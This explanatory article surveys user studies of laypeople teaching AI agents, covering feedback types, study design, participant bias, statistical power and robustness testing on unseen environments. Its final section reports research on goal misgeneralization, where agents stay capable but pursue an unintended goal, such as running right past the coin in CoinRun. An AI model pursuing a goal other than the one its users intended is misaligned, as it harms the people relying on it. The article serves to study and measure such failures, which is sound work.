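# Can laypeople teach and correct AI agents? User studies, and why users' ratings can differ from measured robustness

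## What it means for a layperson to teach an agent

An AI agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, one after another, to carry out a task. Its policy is the rule that turns each observation into an action. Programmers can write a policy by hand, and companies can train one on large amounts of data. An ordinary user can also teach one by showing the agent what to do, correcting it, rating it or instructing it in words. A lay teacher is a user who does this without training in machine learning, robotics or programming, though studies differ on who counts as a layperson.

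Researchers want laypeople to be able to teach robots because, as Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, robots will keep meeting situations nobody prepared them for and will need adjusting to their users' preferences. They assume a teacher who knows something about the task, but not necessarily about robots or teaching. To find out whether such people can succeed, researchers run user studies in which participants teach agents, then examine both the agents and the teachers' opinions of them. Those opinions can differ from how well the agents perform, since a teacher may be pleased with an agent that fails as soon as its surroundings change.

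In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), for example, the agent being taught is a simulated racing car. A person uses a game controller to drive it for a few laps of one track. At every instant, the computer records the car's situation (its speed, heading and the road just ahead) and the person's steering, gas and brake inputs. Imitation learning then adjusts a policy until its actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The person watches the trained car drive by itself, which is called a test run, and decides whether to teach more or stop.

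The training environment is the track where the teaching happens, and an unseen environment is any track not used for teaching. Unseen tracks matter because a policy can suit one track by accident. If nearly every bend on the training track goes left, a car that pulls slightly to the left may look competent there. Robustness is how well the agent performs, by some stated measure, on unseen tracks, from awkward starting positions, or under disturbances such as random jolts to the steering.

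### The ways of teaching

A demonstration is a recording of the teacher doing the task. It gives the learner pairs, each made up of a situation and the action the teacher took in it. A single lap of driving yields hundreds of pairs, so demonstrations carry a lot of information, but they cover only the situations the teacher entered. A careful driver rarely heads for the grass, so their laps contain few examples of how to get back onto the track. The teacher must also be able to do the task with the controls the system provides. Lap times on an unfamiliar controller may be a poor measure of how well someone drives a real car.

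A correction is a change to something the agent did or planned, such as telling a driving agent to brake earlier into the third bend. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally distinguishes a correction, which improves a stretch of the agent's own behaviour, from a demonstration, which stands on its own. The agent learns that the amended version is better than the original, but not whether some other version would be better than both. The teacher doesn't have to drive the whole lap, but does have to watch, spot the error, and know a better action. People can also correct agents that work in text. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey, includes a system that infers a user's preferences from the user's edits to its drafts.

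Evaluative feedback is a judgement of good or bad, a score, or a preference between two test runs. Almost anyone can give it, including people who could never drive the lap. Each judgement carries little information, because "bad" does not identify the better action and may not even identify the fault. As *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, feedback can concern one particular action, a mistaken goal, a general preference, or the limits of the help a person wants. Preferences can also be hard to give when both options are bad. Baraka and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton wearer, who can hardly rank two gaits if both are uncomfortable.

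Ratings also shift with the teacher's expectations. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares, scoring each step from −50 to 50. In the last round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Participants gave its first step an average of 9.8 if their dog had behaved badly until then, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route. Such scores measure improvement or decline at least as much as quality.

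A teacher can use words to state a rule, such as "slow down before bends", that covers situations nobody has shown the agent. The difficulty is then in interpreting the rule, because the agent has to connect the words to quantities it can observe and control, such as how slow to go and how long before the bend to start slowing. The teacher also has to put into words what a practised driver does without thinking.

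*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) shows in theory how much these differences matter to the learner when a task has a sequence of steps to get right. With ten steps and five options at each, a learner that is told only whether the whole sequence is right may have to try 5¹⁰ sequences, nearly ten million. If the teacher points to the first mistake, the learner can work out one step at a time, in about 50 tries at most. If the teacher also corrects that mistake, the learner needs only about ten tries, however many options each step has.

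Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared types of feedback for a learner that tries to infer the teacher's goal instead of copying actions. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the goal most, because each one implies that the chosen actions were better than all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between pairs of runs narrowed it down most. They also proved that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the goal. For the car, this means that more laps of the same track cannot always replace a second track. Both results come from mathematics and simulation, with no human teachers, so they describe what feedback could convey, not how well people give it.

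Lay teachers seem to think of most of these methods unprompted. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 online participants recordings of two learning robots, one cleaning a floor and one pushing a box of medication, and asked how they would help. The answers included ratings, corrections, demonstrations and information such as a map of the room. Some participants chose to leave the robot alone. Others wanted to fit a new sensor or remove some vases, which they could not do with a rating button. The participants did not teach the robots, so the study does not test whether these methods work.

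### Where the research began

An early study found a mismatch between what a system accepts and what people try to express. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had people use rewards to train Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen game. The learning algorithm treated each reward as feedback on what Sophie had just done, but people also used rewards to guide what she should do next. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) report that 15 of 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. All but one player taught Sophie to bake a cake, but the players were not all laypeople, since their average self-rating for machine-learning experience was 3.7 out of 7. When Thomaz and Breazeal altered Sophie to accept guidance, her learning improved.

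Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, then tested whether people's beliefs about the pupil change how they teach, using an agent that learned to play Tetris. Students who knew they were teaching and students who believed they were criticising a recording gave similar amounts of feedback and produced similarly skilled agents. In a second experiment, some agents were programmed to play worse when feedback declined. These agents received somewhat more feedback, but only from successful trainers and with marginal statistical significance, and they learned no better. Later evidence that beliefs matter is stronger. It includes the work with virtual dogs and three sets of experiments by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. In those experiments, people used reward and punishment mainly to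 signal the behaviour they wanted, as if the learner would reason about their intentions.

### A model with the teacher inside it

*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) presents a model of teaching that includes what the teacher believes about the pupil. A model needs to include this belief if teaching depends on it.

Let B be the set of situations the agent should handle, and R the set it can handle after training. Strictly, both are sets of ways of carrying out the task, but for measurement Sena and Howard replace them with a finite list of test conditions, such as the 100 plant positions in a tray. Nobody sees all of R, so the teacher estimates it from a few test runs and prior assumptions about how machines learn. The teacher uses this estimate to decide where to give the next demonstration and when to stop.

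Two measures follow:

- Teaching efficacy = |R ∩ B| / |B|, the share of the required situations that the agent can handle.
- Teaching efficiency = efficacy / number of demonstrations.

In an invented example, the car's task consists of 100 situations, with ten starting positions on each of ten tracks. The teacher gives five demonstrations, all on one track. Afterwards the car completes a lap from all ten starting positions on that track and from 30 of the 90 on the other nine. It handles 40 of the 100 situations, so efficacy is 0.40 and efficiency is 0.40 / 5 = 0.08. If the car can also cross a car park, both scores stay the same, because car parks lie outside B.

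The value of a sixth demonstration depends on what it contains:

| Sixth demonstration, on the same track | Situations handled | Efficacy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering from the edge of the road | 65 | 0.65 | 0.108 |
| Another clean lap from the usual start | 40 | 0.40 | 0.067 |
| A lap that ends in the grass | 34 | 0.34 | 0.057 |

Efficiency should be read alongside efficacy, because a teacher can score higher on efficiency and still produce a far worse car. A teacher who gives one demonstration and leaves the car able to handle ten situations has an efficiency of 0.10 / 1 = 0.10, compared with 0.08 in the example above.

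### Three ways for teaching to fail

Sena and Howard use the model to define three failures that earlier robotics researchers had described informally.

An *incorrect demonstration* is one that is not an example of the task, such as the lap that ends in the grass. It usually happens because the teacher is clumsy with the controls or briefly loses attention. As a result, efficacy stalls or falls.

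An *ambiguous demonstration* is redundant. It adds little or nothing because it is too similar to earlier ones, like the extra clean lap. The teacher has underestimated how much the agent has already learned. Ambiguous and incorrect demonstrations can both leave the efficacy score unchanged, so telling them apart sometimes requires looking at the demonstration itself.

*Undemonstrated states* are required situations that the teacher has not shown and the agent still cannot handle when the teacher considers the job done. In the example, 60 remain after five demonstrations, all on the other nine tracks.

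This last failure follows from overestimating the agent. If the teacher wants the car to handle everything in B and stops once they believe it can, their estimate of R includes all 100 situations. The real R includes only 40, so the teacher wrongly believes the car can handle the other 60. But people also stop because they are bored or out of time, and some policies are too simple to learn the task from any set of demonstrations, so a gap in coverage does not by itself prove a mistaken belief.

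The mistaken belief can easily arise from unrepresentative test runs, even if the teacher judges each run correctly. Suppose the teacher watches four runs, all on the training track, where success is certain. If the four had been drawn at random from the 100 situations, the chance of four successes would have been about 2%. Sena and Howard then ran two experiments to test whether better feedback on what the robot has learned makes better teachers. Guidance can also improve teaching skill itself. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), it led novices to give better demonstrations, even for tasks they had not been trained on.

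### Four questions to keep apart

People who ask whether a layperson "successfully taught" the car may have any of four things in mind.

| Question | What answers it | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent good where the teaching took place? | Scored runs in the training environment | 10 of 10 starts |
| Is it good elsewhere? | Scored runs in unseen environments | 30 of 90 starts |
| Does the teacher think it is good? | The teacher's own rating, or perceived performance | Perhaps 6 out of 7 |
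| Was the teaching system easy to use? | A usability questionnaire | Unknown from the runs |

The 6 out of 7 is a fair summary of what the teacher saw, and is wrong only if the teacher or a reader of the study takes it to cover the other nine tracks. Usability can also differ from all the other measures, since a system may be pleasant to use but produce a bad driver, or be awkward to use but produce a good one. Zhu and colleagues asked all four questions separately, and had teachers rate the car once for the track they had used and again for tracks they had not. If a questionnaire asks only "How well does your car drive?", each teacher has to decide which tracks the question is about.

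## Setting up a study: participants, task and comparison

Answers to those four questions hold only for the people who took part, the task they taught and the system used for comparison. Researchers have to choose all three before the study begins, and statistical analysis can rarely make up for a poor choice.

### Who counts as a layperson

Researchers use "non-expert" or "layperson" for people who are new to machine learning, new to robots, or new only to the method being tested. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, meant people new to the method. Their 12 participants taught a simulated robot arm to account for a feature, such as its distance from a laptop, by dragging the arm from positions where the feature mattered a lot to positions where it no longer did. All 12 came from a university campus and had technical backgrounds, so Bobu and colleagues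 warn that the results apply to people like them and not to the general population.

For *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) recruited computer science and engineering students, half of whom called themselves experts in training robots. This suited their aim of finding out how practitioners should collect large amounts of data, but it would be a mistake to cite the study as evidence about laypeople.

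Other researchers screen participants for experience. In *BlenDAgger*, a study of people correcting a robot arm as it worked, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 15 participants to rate their experience of robotics and of controlling robot arms, each from 0 to 5, and dropped the one person who gave the top rating on both. The rule is lenient, since a person who answered 5 and 4 would have stayed, but the remaining 14 averaged only 1.3 and 0.5. Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025) deliberately kept a mixed group in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, their study of a robot that restocks supermarket shelves.

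| Study | People analysed | Their experience |
|---|---|---|
| Bobu and colleagues | 12 | All technical, but new to the method |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | All computing or engineering students, 6 self-described experts |
| Smith and colleagues | 14 | Little experience of robots, after the removal of one expert |
| Ajanović and colleagues | 16 | 14 new to teaching by demonstration, 9 new to robots, 6 familiar with robot arms |
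| Zhu and colleagues | 34 | 29 with little or no experience of developing AI |

Engineering students are easy to recruit and good at finding faults in a system before the main study. If they can't use a method, everyone else will probably struggle too, but their success is much weaker evidence that laypeople would succeed. A mixed group is more like the public and in principle lets researchers compare novices with experienced users, but 16 people are too few to split into groups.

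A participant who has never built an AI system may have played racing games for years, which would be a large advantage in teaching the simulated car. It is safer to screen separately for experience with machine learning, robots, programming and the control device, and to set the cut-off before seeing any results.

Excluding people for their results is riskier than excluding them for their experience. Zhu and colleagues recruited 39 people. Four did not finish, for personal reasons or because of technical faults unrelated to the agent, and the researchers removed a fifth person whose car was more than three standard deviations slower than average. That car scored 7.3, against an average of about 49, and a car that only steered left would have scored 7.7. There was a statistical reason to leave the score out, because one such value can distort the average of a small group. But this person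 was also a layperson who had tried to teach an agent and failed, so a count of how often lay teaching fails completely should include them, as one of 35.

### A familiar task that is hard to demonstrate

Participants need to understand the task already, or the study partly tests how well the researchers explained it. But they should not be able to do it perfectly, because most teachers in practice know what they want but cannot quite show it, and flawless demonstrations would hide this problem. Zhu and colleagues chose driving a simulated car because it meets both conditions.

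The controls can also be too hard. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had people correct an agent by physically nudging it while telling it what they wanted. Twelve experts tried this on a robot arm in a pilot study. The main study, with 15 non-experts, used a simulated car with a real steering wheel instead, because a robot arm takes so long to learn to control that the learning could have hidden any other effects.

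Ajanović and colleagues took more care than most researchers over how difficult their task was. Their robot had to move a milk carton from a box to a shelf. It could grip the carton only from above in the box and only from the side when placing it on the shelf, so the teacher had to show it how to put the carton down midway and grip it again. Before the study, the researchers listed ten steps and how each could go wrong. Errors occurred in 76% of trials with one teaching method and 55% with the other. The task could not have distinguished the two methods if nearly everyone had succeeded or nearly everyone had failed.

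Researchers also have to decide who sets the goal. Abi Nader and colleagues showed participants the driving they were supposed to teach, and Bobu and colleagues told theirs which feature to teach. Setting the goal for participants gives researchers a known target to score against, but participants then don't have to work out what they want from the agent, which is part of real teaching. Bobu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

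### Practice, and the difference between driving and teaching

If two people teach the car and one ends up with a much worse driver, that person may have chosen poor examples, stopped too soon, or been clumsy with the gamepad. Better guidance on what to show would help with poor examples, while a better controller would help with clumsiness. Clumsiness can be a large factor. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that an unfamiliar remote-control device makes laypeople four to seven times slower at an everyday task. A participant in Bobu and colleagues' study reported knowing what to show the robot but struggling to produce it with the on-screen controls.

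A practice period reduces this problem. Ajanović and colleagues gave participants 15 minutes to practise moving the arm, working the gripper and teaching a simple task with each method. Li and colleagues let people practise until they felt confident, and recorded how long that took as a measure of how hard each control device was to learn. Zhu and colleagues set a pass mark, and used random tracks so that people learned to drive without learning the track they would teach on. But participants could move on after 20 attempts without passing, so the pass mark did not guarantee equal skill.

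Testing participants' driving before they start teaching would better separate driving skill from teaching skill. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), people learned to drive a simulated racing car themselves, with no agent to teach, and each completed eight scored runs before training began. The same test in a teaching study would give every teacher a driving score. Researchers could then check that two groups start with equal driving skill, or compare teachers who drive equally well.

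Practice can go too far if it includes practice at teaching. Bobu and colleagues had participants teach a trial feature and then showed them a picture of what the robot had learned from it. That is a fair test of a product that comes with a tutorial, but not of what people do without training.

Li and colleagues trained all their policies on data from a single demonstrator, who had practised equally with each control device and gave 100 demonstrations per device for each task. Differences between the policies are therefore unlikely to come from differences in skill or style between teachers. But the differences may hold only for that demonstrator, and the 12 participants who rated the devices did not provide the training data.

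### One system each, or both?

In a *between-subjects* design, each participant uses one system, and the researchers compare the groups. In a *within-subjects* design, each participant uses every system, and the researchers compare each person's results across systems.

Zhu and colleagues used a between-subjects design, so nothing a participant learns from one system can affect how they use another, and everyone starts as a beginner. But people differ a great deal in how well they drive and teach, and in small groups these differences can hide an effect of the system or be mistaken for one.

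A within-subjects design largely removes the differences between people but creates *order effects*, because people improve with practice and get worse as they tire. Suppose practice adds six points to whichever system comes second. If everyone starts with system A, practice alone raises B's score by six points. If half start with A and half with B, practice raises each score by three points on average, and the comparison is fair. Splitting the order this way is called *counterbalancing*, and Smith and colleagues and Abi Nader and colleagues both used it. Ajanović and colleagues put their two methods in random order, which has a similar effect but can split a small group unevenly between the two orders.

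Neither remedy works if using one system first affects how people use the other more than the opposite order does. In the supermarket study, one method had teachers divide the task into steps, while the other had them demonstrate it in one go. Teachers who began with the steps might well keep thinking in steps and so demonstrate the whole task better, a benefit that those who began with the whole task would not get in their second session. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, though that reduces the study to a very small between-subjects one.

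A study can also mix within-subject and between-subject designs. Smith and colleagues had each participant try both correction methods but only one of the two tasks, stowing a can in a cupboard or scooping almonds into a bag. Even with one task, the session lasted two hours.

### A baseline that differs in one thing

The comparison system, or *baseline*, should match the new one in everything except the feature under test. In Smith and colleagues' baseline, the person takes full control of the robot arm during a correction, while in the new system the computer blends the person's movements with the robot's own. The new system also makes each change of control gradual, moving halfway to its target at every step. The researchers gave the baseline the same smoothing at the start of each correction, because otherwise the smoothing might have accounted for the new system's advantage.

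It is harder to tell what helped in the racing-car study. The new system accepts spoken-style instructions such as "slow down before turns", uses them to build a policy with a simpler structure, and shows the teacher a written summary of the car's strategy. The baseline does none of this. The car might drive better because the instructions give the learner extra information, or because the summary explains the strategy to the teacher, which might help them choose better demonstrations. The invented speeds below show three ways the same overall benefit could arise.

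| What the teacher has | Only instructions help | Only the summary helps | Each helps a little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Instructions only | 48 | 40 | 44 |
| Summary only | 40 | 48 | 44 |
| Both | 48 | 48 | 48 |

A study that includes only the first and last rows gets 40 and 48 in every case, so researchers also need the two middle rows to tell the cases apart.

Zhu and colleagues reused the demonstrations that participants had already given to the full system, training new policies on them once without the instructions and once without the structure. Both sets of policies did worse, which is good evidence that the instructions and the structure matter to the learner. But the participants had all seen the summaries, so retraining cannot remove any effect the summaries had on their teaching.

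Abi Nader and colleagues came closer to separating the inputs by comparing three versions, which learned from physical corrections, from language, or from both. Participants spoke and steered in every condition, so the amount of work they did was the same. The separation was incomplete, because the "language only" version still gave its language model information about how the physical correction had changed the car's behaviour, to help it interpret the words.

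A baseline that differs in several ways can still be useful if the extra differences are in its favour. Bobu and colleagues compared features that participants taught in a clumsy simulator with a baseline trained on expert demonstrations from a real robot. The participants' features still gave the better result, which is more convincing because the baseline had these advantages. If the baseline had won, the unequal conditions would have made the result almost impossible to interpret.

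### Who decides when teaching stops

An experimenter can set a quota for the data to be collected. Li and colleagues asked for five successful demonstrations with each device, and Bobu and colleagues asked for ten examples of each feature. Quotas are right for comparing kinds of data because every method gets the same amount. They also keep sessions short and predictable.

When a study sets a quota of demonstrations, teachers do not have to judge when the robot has seen enough, as they would at home. The study therefore cannot detect the mistake of stopping too soon, which is part of Sena and Howard's model. Asking for *successful* demonstrations removes another difficulty, that of noticing and discarding bad ones. Baraka and colleagues urge researchers to stop treating human teachers as oracles who patiently supply whatever the learner needs, and a quota of successful demonstrations comes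 close to treating them that way.

Smith and colleagues had a related difficulty. Their participants corrected both an original policy and an improved one, but the second had been improved using experts' corrections, partly because retraining on each participant's data would have taken too long. Participants therefore never saw the result of their own teaching during the session and could not adjust to it.

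To test lay teaching as it would happen in use, a study must let the teacher decide when to stop. Zhu and colleagues did so but required at least four test runs first, which makes people somewhat more careful than they might be at home. Ajanović and colleagues also gave teachers a good deal of freedom but allowed at most three fresh starts per method, within the limits of an hour and the person's fatigue.

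Letting teachers stop when they like makes the results harder to interpret, because a group that ends up with better agents may have taught better or just for longer. Researchers should therefore record how much teaching each person did and save every version of the agent. They can then score those versions and compare teachers after equal amounts of teaching, without affecting when anyone stops. It also helps to ask people why they stopped, since some may have thought the agent was good enough while others were bored.

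### What the bonus pays for

Participants with nothing at stake may stop at the first tolerable result, so researchers often pay for performance. Zhu and colleagues paid participants $15 plus a bonus of up to $5 that depended on how fast the car drove after teaching. The car would start from rest on the track used for teaching, at a point the teacher did not know in advance.

That bonus encourages a teacher to cover the whole of one track but gives no reason to prepare the car for any other. The study's tests on unseen tracks therefore show how much robustness people produce without being paid to aim for it. That is worth measuring, but it doesn't show how much robustness laypeople could achieve if they tried. To measure that, the researchers would have to base the bonus on hidden tracks and tell the teachers so. This would also alert teachers to the danger of teaching too narrowly, and some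 would probably teach differently.

### How many people

With 17 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or larger. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around their average. "Reliably" conventionally means that the study's *power*, its chance of detecting a real difference of that size, is 80% when results are tested for statistical significance at the 5% level.

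For two equal groups of n people, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) standard deviations.

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed to clear that threshold four times out of five. The square root reflects how much the gap between two group averages varies by chance. For n = 17:

- √(2/17) = 0.343
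- 2.80 × 0.343 = 0.96

The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but researchers have to estimate it from the same small groups. Allowing for that raises the answer to 0.99.

In the racing-car study, speeds on the training track averaged around 50, with a standard deviation of about 11.8. The study could reliably detect a true difference between the two systems only if it were at least about 11.7, nearly a quarter of the average speed. Teachers' ratings of how their cars would do on unseen tracks had a standard deviation of about 2, so the groups would have to differ by two points on the seven-point scale. The study would detect a true difference of one point only about three times in ten. "No significant difference" in a study of this size is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equal.

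Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 17 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.7 standard deviations in the sample to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction overstates it.

A study needs about 64 people per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and about four times as many to detect a difference half that size. Running each car hundreds of times makes its score more precise, but it can't replace recruiting more teachers, because differences between teachers are usually the larger source of variation.

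Within-subjects designs, in which each person uses both systems, can detect smaller differences with the same number of participants. If participants' scores on the two systems correlate at 0.5, a within-subjects study with 34 people can detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, while a study that splits them into two groups can detect only a difference about twice as large. This is the main reason robotics researchers, who often have only 12 to 16 participants, put up with order effects.

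Smith and colleagues used *Bayes factors*, which make weak evidence easier to recognise. A Bayes factor of 3 means the data are three times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. They treated values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. Most of their questionnaire comparisons fell in that range, so the study does not establish whether people experienced the two correction methods differently.

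### Participants who want to please

People who take part in a study often work out what the researcher hopes to find, and lean towards it. Psychologists call the cues that give this away *demand characteristics*. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured their effect on opinions of technology, in 450 short interviews in Bangalore. (HCI is human-computer interaction.)

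In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones and said that one of them used her new video player. Of 200 people, 103 preferred that phone and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, while 56 saw no difference. The ratio was lowest, at 1.7, when a local interviewer questioned university students, and highest, at 5, when a foreign interviewer questioned auto-rickshaw drivers through a translator. The differences between these conditions could have been due to chance.

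In their second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video clearly worse by giving it far fewer pixels and half the frame rate. The interviewer either claimed the worse video as her own or claimed neither. Each row below covers 50 people.

| Who answered | Whose video was the bad one | Preferred the bad video | Preferred the good video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody's | 4 | 38 | 8 |
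| Drivers | Local interviewer's | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer's | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody's | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer's | 10 | 38 | 2 |

The bias was clear in every group, and this time it was significantly stronger with the foreign interviewer. The experiment cannot separate the effect of her status from that of having a translator present. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. Politeness may not be the whole explanation. One student praised the better frame rate of one video, though the two were identical, and Dell and colleagues suspect that many participants believed they saw a difference. If so, asking people to be honest, as the script already did, will not help much.

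A teaching study offers many similar cues. Participants have often spent half an hour or more with a system in its builders' laboratory. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have given favourable answers simply because they were in a study. The bias affects the two designs differently. When each person sees only one system, both groups may rate theirs too kindly, which inflates the scores but may leave the difference between them about right. When each person sees both, they may guess which one is new and favour it, which distorts the difference.

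Dell and colleagues advise researchers to distance themselves from the system under test, reduce the social gap between interviewer and participant, and rely more on facts and behaviour than on opinions. In a teaching study, that could mean calling the systems A and B, having someone other than the developer run the sessions, and letting people fill in the questionnaire alone. "On how many of ten new tracks will your car finish a lap?" is a better question than "Do you like how your car drives?", because researchers can check the answer. They can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was meant to show, and see whether those who guessed correctly gave higher ratings. These steps don't remove the bias completely, so a study also needs a measure of the agent that doesn't depend on opinion.

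## Measuring robustness outside the training environment

Researchers can measure robustness by running the agent themselves. Once a participant declares the car finished, the researchers freeze its policy so it stops learning, then let it drive without the participant in settings they chose before the study began. They score each run by a measure they also chose in advance.

Researchers can disagree about what counts as success, even when they watch the same run. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two counted the run as a failure and one as a success. They advise researchers to write out the full criterion, including that the cup must end upright on the table, and to have someone other than its author apply it, because a fresh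 reader notices what it leaves unspecified. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on controlling robot hands. Of these, 98 stated a criterion for success, but no two criteria were the same, and only 70 papers gave the number of trials.

Researchers must also avoid using the test settings to make their own design choices. If they try five learning algorithms and keep the one whose cars do best on the ten test tracks, those tracks no longer count as unseen. They need a separate set of tracks for such decisions. Test settings may also be less new than they seem for agents built on large pretrained models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that even an "unseen" cup may resemble cups in the pretraining data.

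Comparing a driving agent's actions with recorded ones takes fewer resources than letting the agent drive, but a small steering error can put the car somewhere the recorded driver never went, and the recording has no data on what the agent would do from there. *Physical AI* cites a comparison of six versions of a robot policy in which action-matching had an average correlation of only 0.31 with real-world success, while success in a closely matched simulator had a correlation of 0.92.

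Every participant's agent should be tested under the same conditions. This is easy in simulation, but conditions around a physical robot change over time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the lab was reorganised, it failed in all eight runs from the same starting arrangements. Researchers who tested one group's agents before such a change and the other group's after it might credit the difference to the teaching system.

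In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), researchers at the Toyota Research Institute guarded against bias in comparing policies by setting up one starting arrangement at a time and running every policy from it in random order. The robot's operator did not know which policy was running.

### What to vary

A new setting can differ from the old one in many ways, and each can expose a different weakness. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort the possible changes by their effect on what the robot receives and what it ought to do:

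- A *visual* change alters the robot's starting view.
- A *semantic* change alters the wording of the instruction.
- A *behavioural* change alters the correct actions, meaning that an expert would now move differently.

One change can belong to several types. For a robot told to put a carrot on a plate, changing the plate's colour is purely visual. Moving the carrot is both visual and behavioural, because the robot sees it in a new place and has to reach there. The three types combine in seven ways, which Gao and colleagues divide into 22 finer kinds. For the car, the scheme might give the following tests.

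| Change | Category | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Brown grass instead of green | Visual | The policy depends on a colour that should not matter |
| A slippery road that looks normal | Behavioural | Its braking suits only one surface |
| A new track layout | Visual and behavioural | It learned one track, not how to drive |
| A start at the road's edge, facing the grass | Visual and behavioural | The demonstrations contained too few recoveries |
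| "Drive gently" instead of "drive fast" | Semantic and behavioural | It ignores the instruction |

The taxonomy doesn't list random jolts to the steering, but they are worth adding because they show whether the car can recover from small errors. Some tests are pointless for some agents. For example, turning the grass brown doesn't affect a policy that receives only numbers, such as speed and distance from the road's edge.

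A policy's robustness to one kind of change may not predict its robustness to another. Gao and colleagues tested several robot policies on 55 variations of four tasks. The average correlation was 0.84 between scores for different visual changes, but only 0.02 between scores for changes in different categories. These figures are rough because there were so few policies, but they don't support testing one kind of change and assuming the results hold for the rest.

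A single policy can also handle some changes much better than others. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the robot policy ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of runs on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, which contains 10,030 altered versions of those tasks. It scored about 94% or better with changed lighting or backgrounds, but 65.67% with moved cameras and 60.77% when the robot started in a different position. The overall 80% therefore depends partly on how many versions of each kind the test contains. In another test suite, described in *Physical AI*, single changes cut success by 30–50% in relative terms, and combined changes cut it by at least 75%.

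Researchers should also check that a test changes only what they meant to change. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that the software for LIBERO-Plus added stray text to the robot's instructions in 8,493 of the 10,030 versions. Correcting the instructions raised one policy's score by 19.3 points, so the stray text had caused part of the policy's apparent weakness under physical changes.

Tests in harder settings can reveal differences between policies that don't show up in familiar ones. The Toyota researchers trained some policies on many tasks before adapting them to a single task, and trained others on that task alone. The adapted policies were significantly better on 3 of 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions. The researchers aimed for success rates near 50% so that such differences would be visible.

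### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new setting without losing any of its skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents by trial and error on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

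The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent stays capable but behaves as if it had a different goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

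An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so a raw success rate would overstate how often it reaches the coin on purpose. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent touched the coin somewhat more often than that, which suggests the coin influenced it a little. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably.

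The agent might have learned to run to the wall rather than to the right, because the coin had always stood next to a wall. Either would produce the same behavior in ordinary levels, where the wall is at the right-hand end, so the researchers built levels with a wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through, as an agent that had learned to go right would.

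In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to any kind of learning, including learning from examples alone. They gave a language model ten worked examples of evaluating a sum, each with exactly two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The model treated asking a question as part of the task because all ten examples had included one. A lay teacher can easily give ten demonstrations that share a feature the teacher has not noticed.

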